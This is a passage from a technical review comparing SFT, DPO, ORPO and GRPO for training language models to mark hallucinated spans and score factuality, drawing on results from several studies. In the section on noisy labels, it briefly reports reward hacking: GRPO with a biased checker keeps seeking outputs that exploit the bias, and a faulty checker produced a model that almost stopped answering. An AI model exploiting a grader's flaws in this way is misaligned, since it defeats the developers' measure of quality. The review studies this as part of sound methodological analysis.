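Training on good targets alone worked almost as well as ORPO, which adds the rejected outputs to an ordinary SFT loss. ORPO's lead of about one point is therefore a fair estimate of what the rejected outputs contributed.

DPO made both models far worse than before training. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to completions that run past the end of the gap, because DPO's loss doesn't directly teach the model where to stop. But cutting the completions to length recovered only 1.6 points for the 7B model and 3.6 for the 3B model on this test, so most of the drop must have another cause.

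DPO's poor results may come from a fall in the preferred output's probability, which Razin and colleagues found when the two outputs in a pair are very similar. The study's pairs often differed by a single name. ORPO's cross-entropy term would guard against such a fall, which fits its good results. Poor settings are another possible cause. The study completed only four DPO and ORPO runs, one for each method and model size, and lists no separate settings for DPO. If DPO used the same learning rate as SFT, that rate was five times the one Liu and Wang used for DPO on their 8-billion-parameter Llama.

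This experiment trained models to make fewer errors, and none of them flagged anything. The result may not carry over to confidence scores. The developer's code specifies exactly what the model should write, while a fact-checker's grade is one noisy measurement of how likely a sentence is to be true. Still, the experiment shows that adding bad outputs doesn't guarantee better training.

Bad outputs can also help without entering the loss. Erfanian and colleagues had three other models judge whether each invented completion looked correct. They then used SFT to train one model on 5,000 original completions whose invented counterparts few judges had accepted, and another on 5,000 whose counterparts most judges had accepted. The first model matched the original code in 32.7% of cases and the second in 37.7%. The researchers used the invented code only to select gaps where a model is likely to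 go wrong.

### The model's own outputs

GRPO trains on text the model writes during training, so it can correct the mistakes the model is currently making. In LOVEC, GRPO had little advantage over DPO, which used preference pairs fixed in advance. But the sentences in those pairs came from the same model, so DPO was also learning from familiar text.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning lets the model adjust its sentences and scores together, but their figures give little sign that it did. When the models wrote their own answers, average factuality was 0.73 after SFT and GRPO and 0.74 after DPO, and the answers were about equally long. The better scores came mainly from better judgement of similar text.

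Fresh outputs seem to matter more when the model has to write reasoning. *SOPO* compares two ways of further training a model to mark false spans. SFT on 10,000 examples, with reasoning from a teacher that had seen the correct spans, lowered the model's span-F1 from 58.7 to 50.1. GRPO from the same starting point, also with 10,000 examples, averaged 59.5. The starting model had already learned from another model's reasoning, with good results, but that other model had to find the spans itself.

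The TruthRL experiments on abstention suggest the same. Regenerating DPO's preference pairs from the model's current answers reduced wrong answers at first, and GRPO reduced them further. Deciding whether to answer changes a model's behaviour much more than adding a confidence score to a sentence it would have written anyway, which may explain why fixed pairs were enough in LOVEC.

### Noisy labels and the price of rollouts

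LOVEC's results show no sign that a weak fact-checker hurts GRPO most, even though GRPO relies on the checker's grades throughout training. GRPO reached the lowest Brier score with Llama's grades, although GPT-4o graded the test. Random errors in the grades partly cancel over thousands of rollouts. Switching from GPT-4o's grades to Llama's hurt DPO but improved SFT's calibration, perhaps because Llama's grades happened to counteract SFT's overconfidence.

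Systematic checker errors are more dangerous. In the TruthRL experiments, GRPO with a faulty rule-based checker produced a model that almost stopped answering. A biased checker would distort SFT and DPO too, but GRPO keeps searching for outputs that exploit the bias.

GRPO also needs far more computing power than DPO. *SOPO* reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO took 286 GPU-hours and 320,000 rollouts, averaging 2,700 tokens each. Only 41% of the rollouts contributed to updates. Training filtered out the rest, presumably in large part because all the rollouts in a group had earned the same reward. DPO needs a few outputs per prompt, and developers can reuse the preference pairs in later runs.

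LOVEC's comparison of GRPO and DPO is less equal than "one epoch each" suggests. After 4,500 of its 5,667 steps, GRPO had a Brier score of 6.1 on WildHallucinations, slightly worse than the 6.0 DPO reached with GPT-4o's grades. Zhang and colleagues recommend GRPO for developers with ample computing power and DPO for those without it.

### What the gaps between SFT and GRPO prove

The evidence that reinforcement learning beats SFT for marking spans comes mainly from two studies. In one of them, Su and colleagues' RL4HS experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points higher in average span-F1 with GRPO than with SFT. They conclude that the reasoning learned through reinforcement learning is highly beneficial, and that reinforcement learning with span-level rewards is necessary.

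The gap between the SFT and GRPO models combines the effect of the objective with that of reasoning, so it can't establish either effect separately. The GRPO model reasoned before listing spans, while the SFT model listed them immediately. Separating the two effects would take two more runs, one with SFT on examples that include reasoning and one with GRPO without reasoning.

In *SOPO*, the SFT model also reasoned before listing spans, and the GRPO model beat it by only 1.5 points (60.2 against 58.7). The GRPO model averaged 59.5 over ten evaluation runs, which would reduce the gap to 0.8 points, although the SFT score comes from a single run. The GRPO model had also trained on 10,000 more examples. Reasoning probably accounts for part of the larger gap in RL4HS, but the difference between the two gaps doesn't measure its effect, because the studies used different models and data splits.

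The gaps also vary by task. A positive number in the table means that GRPO was ahead.

| RAGTruth task | RL4HS, span-F1 | SOPO, span-F1 | SOPO, F1 for whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +7.1 | +0.9 | −4.1 |
| Question answering | +3.7 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Data-to-text | +1.5 | +3.5 | 0.0 |

GRPO helped least with data-to-text in RL4HS, but that task accounted for nearly all of the gain in *SOPO*. If reinforcement learning had one general advantage in locating errors, we would expect the results to be more similar. SFT did as well or better on every task at deciding whether an answer contains any error.

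Model size matters at least as much as the objective in these results. In RL4HS, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with SFT scored 55.4, higher than the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. CAPO, the paper's corrected version of GRPO, outscored SFT by 5.8 points in the smaller model but by only 2.9 in the larger one.

F1 scores also don't show that GRPO gained mainly in precision in both studies and lost recall in *SOPO*. A reader who wants few false alarms would prefer the GRPO model, while someone who checks every flag and worries about missed errors might prefer SFT.

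A more decisive experiment would sample reasoning from the model itself, keep the attempts with the best spans, and use them for SFT on the same examples as GRPO. If SFT matched GRPO, most of GRPO's original advantage would have come from training on the model's own successful attempts. If it didn't, GRPO's use of unsuccessful attempts or its repeated sampling would be the more likely cause.

### Choosing an objective

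The table sets out how the objectives compare for training flags, with the strongest evidence for each.

| Objective | Data needed | Strength | Typical failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Texts with correct flags | Teaches the format at low cost | Overconfident scores | F1 of 84.7 for whole answers in *SOPO*, against 84.0 for GRPO |
| DPO | Pairs with the same text and different flags | Concentrates training on the flags | Preferred output can become less likely | Liu and Wang: AUROC up from 0.605 to 0.648 |
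| ORPO | The same pairs, but no reference model | Keeps the preferred output likely | May add little to SFT | Erfanian and colleagues: about one point above SFT, for fewer errors only |
| GRPO | A checker that can score every new output | Can reward the final measure directly | Marks too little, or exploits a biased checker | Zhang and colleagues: calibration error down from 15.2% to 2.5% |
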